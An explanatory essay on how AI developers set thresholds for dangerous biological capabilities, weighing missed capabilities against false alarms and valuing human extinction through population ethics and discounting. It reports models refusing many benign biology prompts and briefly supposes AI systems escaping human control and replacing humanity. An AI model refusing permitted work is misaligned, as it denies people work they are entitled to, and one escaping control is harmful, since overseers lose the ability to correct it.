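# Discounting, extinction and future generations in thresholds for catastrophic AI capabilities

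## How the cost of a missed capability sets a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI model must get extra safeguards or stay unreleased. The companies that build the most advanced models write these thresholds into their safety policies and test new models against them. Under OpenAI's threshold for biology, a model has "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The decision to treat a model as having crossed a threshold is called a designation. It brings filters that block certain questions, monitoring of users, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

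Tests rarely show for certain whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People can roughly estimate what users lose from a needless restriction. The loss from overlooking a model that then helps someone end humanity is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much weight people not yet born deserve. Economists and philosophers give answers that differ by many orders of magnitude, and these differences directly affect where the threshold should be.

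Developers set thresholds for capability because it is easier to measure than risk, but it is only a proxy for risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. They recommend that companies use explicit limits on risk to help set capability thresholds.

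### Why tests leave a probability

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can help a novice make a pandemic agent, a germ that could spread around the world. The decisive experiment would be to give the model to untrained people and see whether any of them succeeds. That is too dangerous to do, so testers rely instead on exams, expert opinion and laboratory work with harmless organisms.

In July 2025, OpenAI had to decide about such a model, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, contains mixed evidence. The model scored higher than its predecessors on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about practical know-how that is seldom published, it scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts. Seven invited specialists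 rated many of its answers close to expert level, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but designated it anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company could not be sure the model had the ability (Fortune, 2025). Even a low test score leaves some probability that a model has the ability, because better prompting or further training might draw out skills the testers never saw. OpenAI therefore treats its scores as a lower bound.

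*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading models of the day without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the second (6.6%).

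That result is less reassuring than it looks because it rests on only nine successes in total. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances, and the researchers put the probability of some improvement at 85.5%. Even if the 1.4 figure were exact, people could disagree about whether a gain of that size counts as "meaningful" help.

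Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had the same problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is only weak evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. In February 2026 Anthropic also reported that confidently ruling out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

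With newer models, some of the doubt is now about the next threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for the level above, Critical. In a review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the models belong at Critical in biology but was not confident that they don't. Outside testing did little to resolve the doubt. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with unusually good access, tested a version of Astra without its biological safeguards, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

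The developer ends up with a probability, p, that the model has the dangerous ability. Estimating p means weighing exam scores, trials and opinions without a formula, so two careful people can reach different numbers.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss happens when a model has the dangerous ability but its developer treats it as if it doesn't. In the pandemic case, the developer releases the model without the extra filters, and a novice who would otherwise have failed may get the help he needs. A false alarm happens when the developer designates a model as having the ability when it doesn't. Biologists and students then meet refusals that protect nobody, the company pays for monitoring and security it did not need, and any delay in release delays the model's benefits for everyone.

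Models can refuse a substantial share of benign questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond over time to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, meaning that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask them. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the benign prompts until early November 2026, when the figure rose to about 57%.

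A developer can reverse a false alarm, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that a missed capability made possible. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them, and said that it might remove them if the model fell short of the threshold. The harm from a false alarm stops once somebody discovers the error, although with tests this ambiguous that could take a while.

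People weigh these errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns outside inspection of AI companies, notes about its own thresholds that some people would tolerate unnecessary audits, while others would tolerate dangerous companies going unaudited. Such a tolerance can be expressed as a number with simple arithmetic.

### The threshold probability

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Each is measured relative to the correct decision in the same situation, so correct decisions have zero cost.

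| | The model has the ability (probability p) | The model lacks it (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Designate | 0 | F |
| Do not designate | M | 0 |

A developer that designates faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because designation is a mistake only if the ability is absent. A developer that does not designate faces p × M. Designation is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (F + M) > F, so the two options break even at

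**p\* = F / (F + M).**

This is the threshold probability, above which designation has the lower expected cost. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, p\* is 50%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, p\* is 1%. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent makes sense under this rule, because someone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm should not wait for definitive evidence, or even until the model is more likely than not to have the ability.

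The rule simplifies the decision by assuming that the developer cares only about expected cost and has only two options. A real company can also run another month of tests or release the model to a few customers first.

### What goes into the cost of a miss

Suppose the catastrophe in question is human extinction. The cost of a miss then splits into parts:

**M = q × L × (1 + K).**

Here q is the chance that a missed capability leads to an extinction that designation would have prevented. L is the value of the remaining lives of people now alive. K, the future-to-present ratio, is the value of all future people's lives divided by L, so extinction destroys a value of L × K in addition to L.

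For any real model, q is likely to be small because several things must all happen. Someone must want to cause a catastrophe, get decisive help from the model, succeed in the laboratory, and release something that kills everyone, not just very many people. It must also be true that the safeguards would have stopped this person. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies setting thresholds seem to focus on whether a model could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. This formula includes that likelihood in q.

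L and F need a common unit, and much of the cost of a false alarm is money. Economists convert between money and deaths with the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, sets out the method. If people would each pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is 1,000 times that, or $5 million.

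A running example shows how the pieces fit. Its numbers are purely illustrative; they are not estimates of the danger from any model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Remaining lives of the 8 billion people now alive | 1 |
| F | Cost of a false alarm | 0.000001 (as bad as 8,000 deaths) |
| q | Chance that a miss leads to an extinction that designation would have prevented | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) |
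| K | Future-to-present ratio | 0 |

At the invented $5 million per life, this false alarm would cost $40 billion. With K at zero, future people add nothing, and M is 0.00001 × 1 × 1 = 0.00001, as bad as 80,000 deaths. A miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, and

p\* = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00001) = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

At that probability, each option results in roughly 7,300 expected deaths. A developer should designate the model if they think it is 15% likely to have the ability, but not if they think it is 5% likely.

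Strictly, the example's M is slightly too large because it ignores the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users of a dangerous model. M compares a miss with the correct decision, so this burden should be subtracted from M. If the burden is F whether or not the model is dangerous, p\* rises from 9.1% to 10%.

With K left open and the other values unchanged, p\* = 1 / (11 + 10K). If future lives are together worth nine times as much as present ones (K = 9), p\* drops to just under 1%. A q of 1 in 10,000 with K at zero gives the same threshold, because q and 1 + K are multiplied together. A tenfold uncertainty about q, which seems modest for an event with no precedent, therefore moves the threshold as much as the choice between ignoring future lives and valuing them at nine times the present ones.

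The assumption that the catastrophe is extinction matters a lot. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts extinction with wars, depressions and pandemics, after which people rebuild. Most later generations still get to live after a recoverable disaster, so K is close to zero however much they count. Such disasters still add to M, and could easily make up most of it when K is small. Suppose a miss also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. That would add another 0.00001 to M and lower p\* to about 4.8% without any appeal to future people.

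For extinction itself, K depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether it is a loss if future people never exist. If it is, the second is how fast to discount their wellbeing because it comes later. The third is how long humanity would otherwise last, since a miss does not cause the loss of centuries that another disaster would have prevented anyway. If the answer to the first question is no, the other two don't matter, because K is zero and the threshold in the example stays at 9.1%.

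## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

With K at zero, the end of humanity is exactly as bad as eight billion deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it would be far worse. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say yes, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

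His reason is how much time humanity has left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of people survive a war, they can rebuild, and nearly all of human history still lies ahead.

In the notation of the running example, the loss from the first step is 0.99 × L. The second step adds only 0.01 × L in deaths, but it also adds a loss of L × K, because only the war that kills everyone ends the future (assuming that the survivors of the other war recover fully). The second step is therefore bigger when 0.01 + K is more than 0.99, that is, when K is above 0.98. So anyone who agrees with Parfit must think that all future people together count for at least about as much as everyone now alive, and for a good deal more if the second step is to be "very much" greater. A K of 0.98 lowers p\* from 9.1% to 4.8%.

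Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the main difference from extinction is that others will survive them, and asks why that matters. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts the answers into three groups. Roughly, equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the dying it involves (K = 0), further-loss views hold that something more is lost (K above 0), and pro-extinctionist views hold that the absence of future people would be an improvement (K below 0).

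### Counting only people who exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who never exist can't miss out on anything, so K is zero and p\* stays at 9.1%.

The appeal of this view is clearest in small cases. If a couple decide against having a fourth child who would have been happy, they do not seem to have made the world worse or let anybody down. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call the second half the intuition of neutrality.

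K can still be slightly above zero if the catastrophe comes late. Suppose it happens ten years after the model's release, and 1.3 billion children have been born by then. They die too, and if each counts as much as one person now alive, K is about 0.16 and p\* is 7.9%.

Neutrality is harder to accept for miserable lives, because hardly anyone thinks it is neither good nor bad to create a child who will know only agony. Many defenders of neutrality therefore adopt what the philosopher Jeff McMahan named the asymmetry: adding a happy life is neutral, but adding a miserable one is bad. The asymmetry creates a problem for judging extinction, because any long future will contain some miserable lives. If those lives count against the future and happy ones add nothing, K is negative however well most people live. A K of −0.5 would raise p\* to 16.7%.

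A defender can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones without being a gain in themselves, so a mostly happy future has zero rather than negative value. This preserves K = 0, but it needs its own justification, because it makes happiness matter only when there is misery to offset. McMahan has tried to explain why extinction nevertheless seems the worst outcome. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts three points in McMahan's explanation but argues that it needs a fourth, closely tied to the asymmetry, that McMahan has not established.

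Another difficulty is the non-identity problem. In the standard example, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a poor start in life, though its life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. Her choice seems worse, but it is not worse for the child she had, who would otherwise never have existed.

The same thing happens with large policies, which change who meets whom and when they conceive. Releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people would too. After some years, many of the children alive would not have existed if the developer had decided otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, a pandemic that the release made possible would not count as worse for those children, provided their short lives had been worth living. Most of the 1.3 billion children in the example above would therefore be left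 out of the calculation, which is hard to believe.

Parfit thought such conclusions could do damage. He wrote that it would be better if people deciding whether to expand nuclear energy falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of its future victims, because they would be more likely to decide correctly.

Some philosophers now accept the awkward verdict that the girl did nothing wrong. Others have developed "wide" person-affecting views, which let us prefer the better-off child even though the two children are different people. Such a view can compare one set of future people with another and still be neutral about whether any future people exist, so K can stay at zero.

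Most people do not seem to share the intuition of neutrality. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that people thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. In an earlier study they describe, the economist Dean Spears asked whether a future child's happiness or suffering was relevant to a couple's decision to have it. Nearly 75% of participants thought both were relevant, and only 15% thought suffering alone was. Defenders of neutrality therefore can't simply appeal to common sense, though these findings don't refute their view.

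### Counting every future life

On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, so every future life worth living adds to K. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, that humanity could have at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. That is over a million for each person now alive. With K at one million and no discounting, p\* in the example is about 1 in 10 million, and no test of a model could lower the probability of a dangerous ability that far.

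The argument for the total view starts from a difficulty with the asymmetry. If a life of agony makes the world worse because of what it is like for the person living it, a happy life should make the world better for the same reason. The total view also gives a simple answer to the non-identity problem, which is that waiting to have a child is better because the later child will have more wellbeing, even though it will be a different child.

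The Australian Treasury lecture on extinction acknowledges that the total view has difficulties, but says it is hard to believe that additional good lives have no value, since citizens talk about being good ancestors and parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone can want their great-great-grandchildren to flourish if they exist without thinking it better that they exist, just as a host can want guests to enjoy dinner without wanting more guests.

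The standard objection to the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher reduces it to a choice between a world of ten billion people with very high quality of life and a world of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. If only total wellbeing counts, the second world is better once its population is large enough. Parfit rejected this conclusion, but some philosophers who hold the total view reply that he should have accepted it, because intuition is a poor guide to such large numbers.

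A reply that fits extinction better is that the two worlds trade quality against quantity, while a missed capability may lead to a choice between a future with good lives and no future at all. A person can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that billions of excellent lives are worth having. But they can't easily say how much K should be, because they have given up the simple sum and need something to replace it. Alexandrie and Eden call Parfit's reasoning about the two wars the long-run argument. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a summary of their work, this argument relies on a general form of the total view and underlies published cost-effectiveness studies of asteroids, climate change and pandemics.

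### Alternatives to the sum

One replacement is the average view, which ranks outcomes by how well off people are on average, so a future of ten billion people and a future of ten trillion can be equally good. On this view, if humanity simply stopped having children, the result would be a loss when later people would have been better off than the average so far, and a gain when they would have been worse off. The average view has no single K because it does not add up losses as the example does, and because a given loss lowers the average less when more people live later.

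Few moral philosophers accept the average view. If ten people live in extreme misery, adding an eleventh who is slightly less miserable raises the average, so the view counts this as an improvement. Parfit imagined two hells. In one, ten people suffer great agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The average is worse in the first hell, but it is very odd to think that hell worse overall. Caviola and colleagues were surprised to find that participants judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Participants who were prompted to reflect leaned more towards judging by the total.

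A critical-level view still sums value across lives, but a new life adds value only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some level above zero. Suppose the total view gives K = 2, and future lives average 10 units of wellbeing. If the critical level is 5, each life adds half as much value as it does on the total view, so K is 1 and p\* is 4.8%. If the critical level is 12, K falls to −0.4 and p\* rises to 14.3%.

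The bar avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because lives barely worth living fall below it. But adding people who are glad to be alive can then make the world worse, and adding enough of them could be worse than adding a few people in agony. Defenders usually answer that the bar should be low, which reduces that problem but leads to something closer to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Parfit hoped that quality of life would always count, while the value of having more people would reach a ceiling within any one period. Each new century would have its own ceiling, so a long future would still be worth a great deal. K would grow with the number of centuries even if it stopped growing with the number of people in each.

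He then found a problem with this proposal. Suppose nearly everyone in an enormous future population lives extremely well, but one person in ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the suffering keeps adding up, so the proposal implies that the outcome is very bad. If the same lives are spread over many centuries, it implies that the outcome is very good. He called this the Absurd Conclusion, said he could not believe it, and admitted that he had not found the theory he was looking for.

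### Losses other than missing lives

Extinction might be a special loss even if extra lives are not a gain. Parfit noted that his verdict on the two wars would also appeal to people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries, and extinction would prevent them.

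The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers how the prospect of a human future affects people now alive. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. A cancer researcher in that position might see little point in carrying on. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because the prospect of humanity's imminent end does more than the prospect of our own death to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering.

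Scheffler's argument gives even a strict person-affecting view a reason to count extinction as worse than the deaths alone, because the loss he describes falls on existing people. If that loss made each of their deaths 20% worse, p\* would fall from 9.1% to 7.7%. But much of the harm comes from knowing that the end is near. A pandemic that killed everyone within weeks would give people little time to lose faith in their projects, though the projects would still fail. The argument applies more strongly to a slow extinction, such as one caused by worldwide infertility.

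*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, other things equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the right response to that value. People similarly protect great works of art without wanting as many of them as possible.

On this second approach, the loss does not grow with the number of future people, which avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the enormous K of the total view. But the loss is hard to quantify. If the final value of humanity equals the value of everyone's remaining lives, extinction is twice as bad as in the base example and p\* is 4.8%. We cannot tell from the argument whether that figure is ten times too high or too low.

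In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2020) asks instead what would make it wrong to cause or allow extinction. She considers four possible reasons: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or death, and people would suffer psychological trauma. On her contractualist approach, an act is wrong, roughly, if someone could reasonably object to any rule that allowed it. Only the last two reasons pass this test, because someone who is never born has no standing to object and civilisation is not a person.

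Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that possible people can have moral claims. In their view, critics assume these claims would have to be equivalent to those of existing people, and Parfit's work shows otherwise. Weaker claims can still be large in total. If the lives of future people were together worth 1,000 times those of people now alive, and counted at a tenth of full weight, K would be 100 and p\* about 0.1%.

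### How the public judges extinction

Schubert and colleagues based an experiment on Parfit's two wars. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, were then asked whether the difference was bigger between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers classed those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

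The researchers also varied the scenario. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In the "utopia" version, survivors went on to a very long future better than today in every conceivable way. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

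| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 46.6% | 28.8% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50.3% | 39.5% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

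Parfit was right about what most people think. The researchers attribute this to people focusing on the victims and neglecting the long term, which fits the higher figures for zebras, sterility and the reminder. But the sterility effect was not statistically significant in the American sample, so the evidence for the focus on victims is less consistent than it looks from the British results alone. The reminder may also have hinted at which answer the researchers had in mind. Even with it, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first difference.

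With 80% deaths, the second difference is bigger when K is above 0.6, which gives a p\* below 5.9%. About a quarter of the British public answered the standard version as if their K were above 0.6, and about three-quarters did so in a version in which the future was a utopia. Participants were not asked for K directly, and some may have been thinking of lost culture rather than missing lives. But the increase suggests that many people care about the future once they believe it will be good. In a separate American survey of 183 people, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

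Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly about extinction within a century instead of repeating the comparison of differences. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of participants called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. Of the three reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly, two go beyond the deaths themselves (the loss of all human progress and a failed duty to protect future generations), and the third is the pain of those who die.

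Americans still ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median chance at which they would make preventing it the top priority was 30%. That 30% is not a p\*, because it concerns the whole world's priorities rather than a single precaution with a known cost. Teaching participants to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change their priorities, so a regulator probably could not infer a value of K from public opinion.

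### Whether the future would be good

K is large only if the future would be worth having. Bostrom and others think it would be, because they expect a civilisation with very powerful technology either to destroy itself or to use that technology to improve life enormously. If they are right, most of the futures that extinction would prevent are good. But a civilisation might also survive and have its technology sustain tyranny or large-scale suffering for a very long time.

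Animal welfare could outweigh all of these considerations. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, sentient vertebrates may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one. The lecture also reports O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may have more suffering than wellbeing in their lives. If so, total wellbeing on Earth may already be negative. This does not by itself favour human extinction, because wild animals would go on suffering without us, and O'Brien argues that future humans might be able to help them. But future humans might also keep more animals in bad conditions, or take wildlife to other planets.

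Some people would value extinction differently even if most future lives were happy. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that our reaction to extinction is partly a reaction to violence, frustrated preferences and a lack of consent. It uses a thought experiment without those elements to question whether preventing happy lives is bad at all. In Schubert and colleagues' sterility version, nobody is killed, but people can't have children they may want, so it doesn't show what people would think of a wholly voluntary extinction.

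If the future's value is uncertain, K can be based on its average value. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good future worth 4 × L and a 40% chance of a bad one worth −1 × L. Then K is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and p\* is 1/31, or 3.2%. If the bad future is worth −6 × L instead, the average is zero and p\* is 9.1%, the same threshold as on the person-affecting view but for a different reason. If K falls to −1, the expected gain from having no future cancels out the loss of present lives. M is then zero, and there is no reason in the example to designate a model.

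One argument for surviving anyway is that later generations will know more. They can stop having children if they conclude that humanity does more harm than good, whereas nobody can undo extinction. But Handfield argues that impartial reasons will probably come to favour ending the species at some point, while the final generations will have attachments and projects that give them reasons to continue. They might therefore not stop even if they should. They might also be wiser than we are, so the value of waiting depends on which is more likely.

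### AI successors

If AI caused humanity's extinction, it might leave behind systems that do valuable things. On the total view, it does not matter in principle whether wellbeing belongs to humans or machines, so long as machines can have it. The sciences and arts might also continue without us, which the people in Parfit's second group would have some reason to welcome. If K is 2 and there is a 50% chance of successors just as valuable as the people they replace, the expected loss of future value is halved, so K is effectively 1 and p\* rises from 3.2% to 4.8%.

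One reason not to rely on this is that nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. A world of machines that feel nothing would contain no wellbeing. Systems that had escaped human control might also pursue something worthless or create minds that suffer, in which case the successors would make K larger rather than smaller. L does not shrink in any of these cases, because everyone now alive still dies.

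People who value humanity for its own sake may value human beings in particular or the knowledge and culture they share. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns discusses Frick's example of humans who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick comments that the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If shared knowledge and culture matter that much, machines that inherited them might preserve part of humanity's value. But someone who cares about human beings in particular, as people care about their own families, would see such machines as a poor substitute.

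AI successors are irrelevant to the pandemic in the running example, because AI systems still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. A virus that killed everyone would soon stop the machines too. But the worry about automated AI research includes systems that could eventually maintain themselves, so a developer who holds the total view would have to put a number on the value of such successors when setting a threshold for it.

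## Discounting for impatience and for economic growth

If future people's wellbeing counts, the size of K depends on how quickly, if at all, its weight falls the later they live. Economists express this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, $100 due in a century is worth about $5 today.

A standard formula for the rate is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of saving in 1928:

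**r = ρ + ηg**

Here r is the discount rate for money. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast the gain from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The product ηg is growth discounting.

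Growth discounting makes sense even to someone who cares equally about every generation. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century, and a dollar will matter less to them than to us. Pure time preference discounts wellbeing itself. With a ρ of 1%, a day of agony a hundred years from now counts for about 37% as much as the same day now, even if the sufferer is no richer than we are.

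### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later, and blamed the habit on a weak imagination. Nicholas Stern took much the same position in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. On this view, someone's date of birth is no better a reason to neglect them than their place of birth. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gave a discount rate for money of 1.4%.

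William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, objected that people do not behave as if the rate were that low. He chose ρ and η together so that his model would match the returns people earn on investments, partly because he thought economists who advise a democracy shouldn't replace the public's preferences with their own ethics. A ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2% give a discount rate of 5.5%. He also argued that if other investments return 5.5%, a climate project that returns 1.4% leaves later generations poorer than they could have been.

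These rates give very different present values over long periods. In *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe*, James, an economist at the London School of Economics, compares Stern's 1.4% with a market rate of 6%. A benefit of $1 a year for ever, starting in 100 years, is worth a few cents today at 6% and about $17 at 1.4%. He objects that the market rate leads us to spend too little on preventing extinction, and that the low rate has us making policy for people in the very distant future about whom we know nothing.

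Nordhaus made a similar complaint with an invented example. Suppose scientists discover a flaw in the climate that will cost 0.1% of consumption every year forever, starting in about two centuries. Under Stern's values, people today should be willing to give up more than half of one year's world consumption to remove it, because the small losses never end and are barely discounted for being far in the future.

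The economist Partha Dasgupta raised another objection to Stern's very low ρ, which is that it can require people to save far too much. In a simple economy where capital returns 4% a year, Stern's parameter values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income. That is absurd, but raising η to 2 while keeping ρ at 0.1% cuts the figure to about 49%, because a higher η gives less weight to making rich descendants richer. Unlike raising ρ, raising η has no direct effect on how much future lives count.

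Nordhaus's reasons are much weaker when the loss is extinction. His point about returns assumes that someone will be alive to collect them, and no investment can compensate people who never exist. Interest rates are also weak evidence about ρ here, since they mostly reflect how people trade their own spending now against their own spending later. We can learn little from them about how people would weigh the lives of strangers in other centuries. A government might still owe its citizens some deference if they really do care less about the distant future, but it would need better evidence of that than interest rates.

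In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) say such evidence is scarce. They recommend keeping ρ at 0.5%, based partly on expert opinion, and treat 0% and 0.5% as the plausible values.

A constant ρ has strange results when applied from the past. At 1%, a person living 10,000 years ago should have preferred one extra second of life to the existence of everyone alive today. Even at 0.1%, the eight billion of us would have counted for about as much as 365,000 of that person's contemporaries.

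A constant ρ of 1% requires caring nearly three times as much about people living in 2500 as about people living in 2600, which few people do. Someone who cares most about their own children and grandchildren can avoid this by letting the weight fall for a few generations and then level off. But if every later generation keeps even 1% of full weight and humanity never ends, K is infinite.

### The wait and the lost future

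Discounting affects M over two periods. The first is the wait between a model's release and the catastrophe it makes possible. The second is the future that would have followed without the catastrophe.

If the pandemic in the running example comes ten years after release, the wait is short enough that even discounting at 7% a year only about halves the loss. With K at zero, M falls from 0.00001 to about 0.000005, and p\* rises from 9.1% to 16.4%. With Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, M falls by 14% and p\* is 10.4%. These changes matter, but a small error in q could easily outweigh them.

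The lost future could last for centuries or much longer, and over such periods its present value depends almost entirely on the discount rate. In the Australian Treasury lecture on extinction, the minister and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that rates of 3% to 5% make sense for streams of income. He notes that applying 5% to lives would make one life today outweigh eight billion lives 500 years from now, which he expects most people to reject. At 1%, one life today would be worth about 145 lives in 500 years, and at 0.1%, fewer than two.

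Leigh's comparison counts against anyone who discounts lives at 5%. It counts less against an economist who discounts money at 5%, because most of that rate may be for economic growth rather than impatience.

### Why growth discounting drops out for lives

Let c be consumption per person and u'(c) the wellbeing that someone gains from one more dollar. Let V(c) be the wellbeing in a life at that level of consumption. Dividing V(c) by u'(c) converts the life into dollars, so a life in year t is worth

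V(c in year t) / u'(c in year t)

in the money of that year. This is the same idea as the value of a statistical life. People who gain little from an extra dollar will give up many dollars to reduce their risk of death.

To compare this sum with money today, an economist discounts it at r. The Ramsey rule comes from comparing how much good a dollar does at different times, so the discount factor can also be written as

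exp(−rt) = exp(−ρt) × u'(c in year t) / u'(c today).

When the value of the life is multiplied by this factor, u'(c in year t) appears once on the top and once on the bottom, and it cancels. The value today is

**exp(−ρt) × V(c in year t) / u'(c today).**

Economic growth makes a later dollar worth less, but it also raises the dollar value of a later life in the same proportion. These two effects cancel, so only ρ, the discount rate for impatience, makes a life count for less because it comes later.

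The running example uses an invented value of $5 million per life. If ρ is 1%, η is 2 and growth is 2%, then r is 5%. In 100 years people will be about 7.4 times as rich, and an extra dollar will do about one fifty-fifth as much good as it does today. A life with the same wellbeing as today's will therefore be worth about $273 million in their money. Discounted at 5% a year, that is $1.84 million today, the same as $5 million discounted at 1% a year.

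Keeping the value of a life at $5 million and discounting it at the full 5% is a mistake. It values a life 100 years away at about $34,000, which is too low by a factor of about 55, even before allowing for any rise in V. At 200 years, the factor is about 3,000.

Faster growth makes the mistake worse. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, r would be 21% with the same ρ and η. Someone who applied that rate to a fixed value per life would treat the lives of people 20 years from now as almost worthless, just because those people would be rich.

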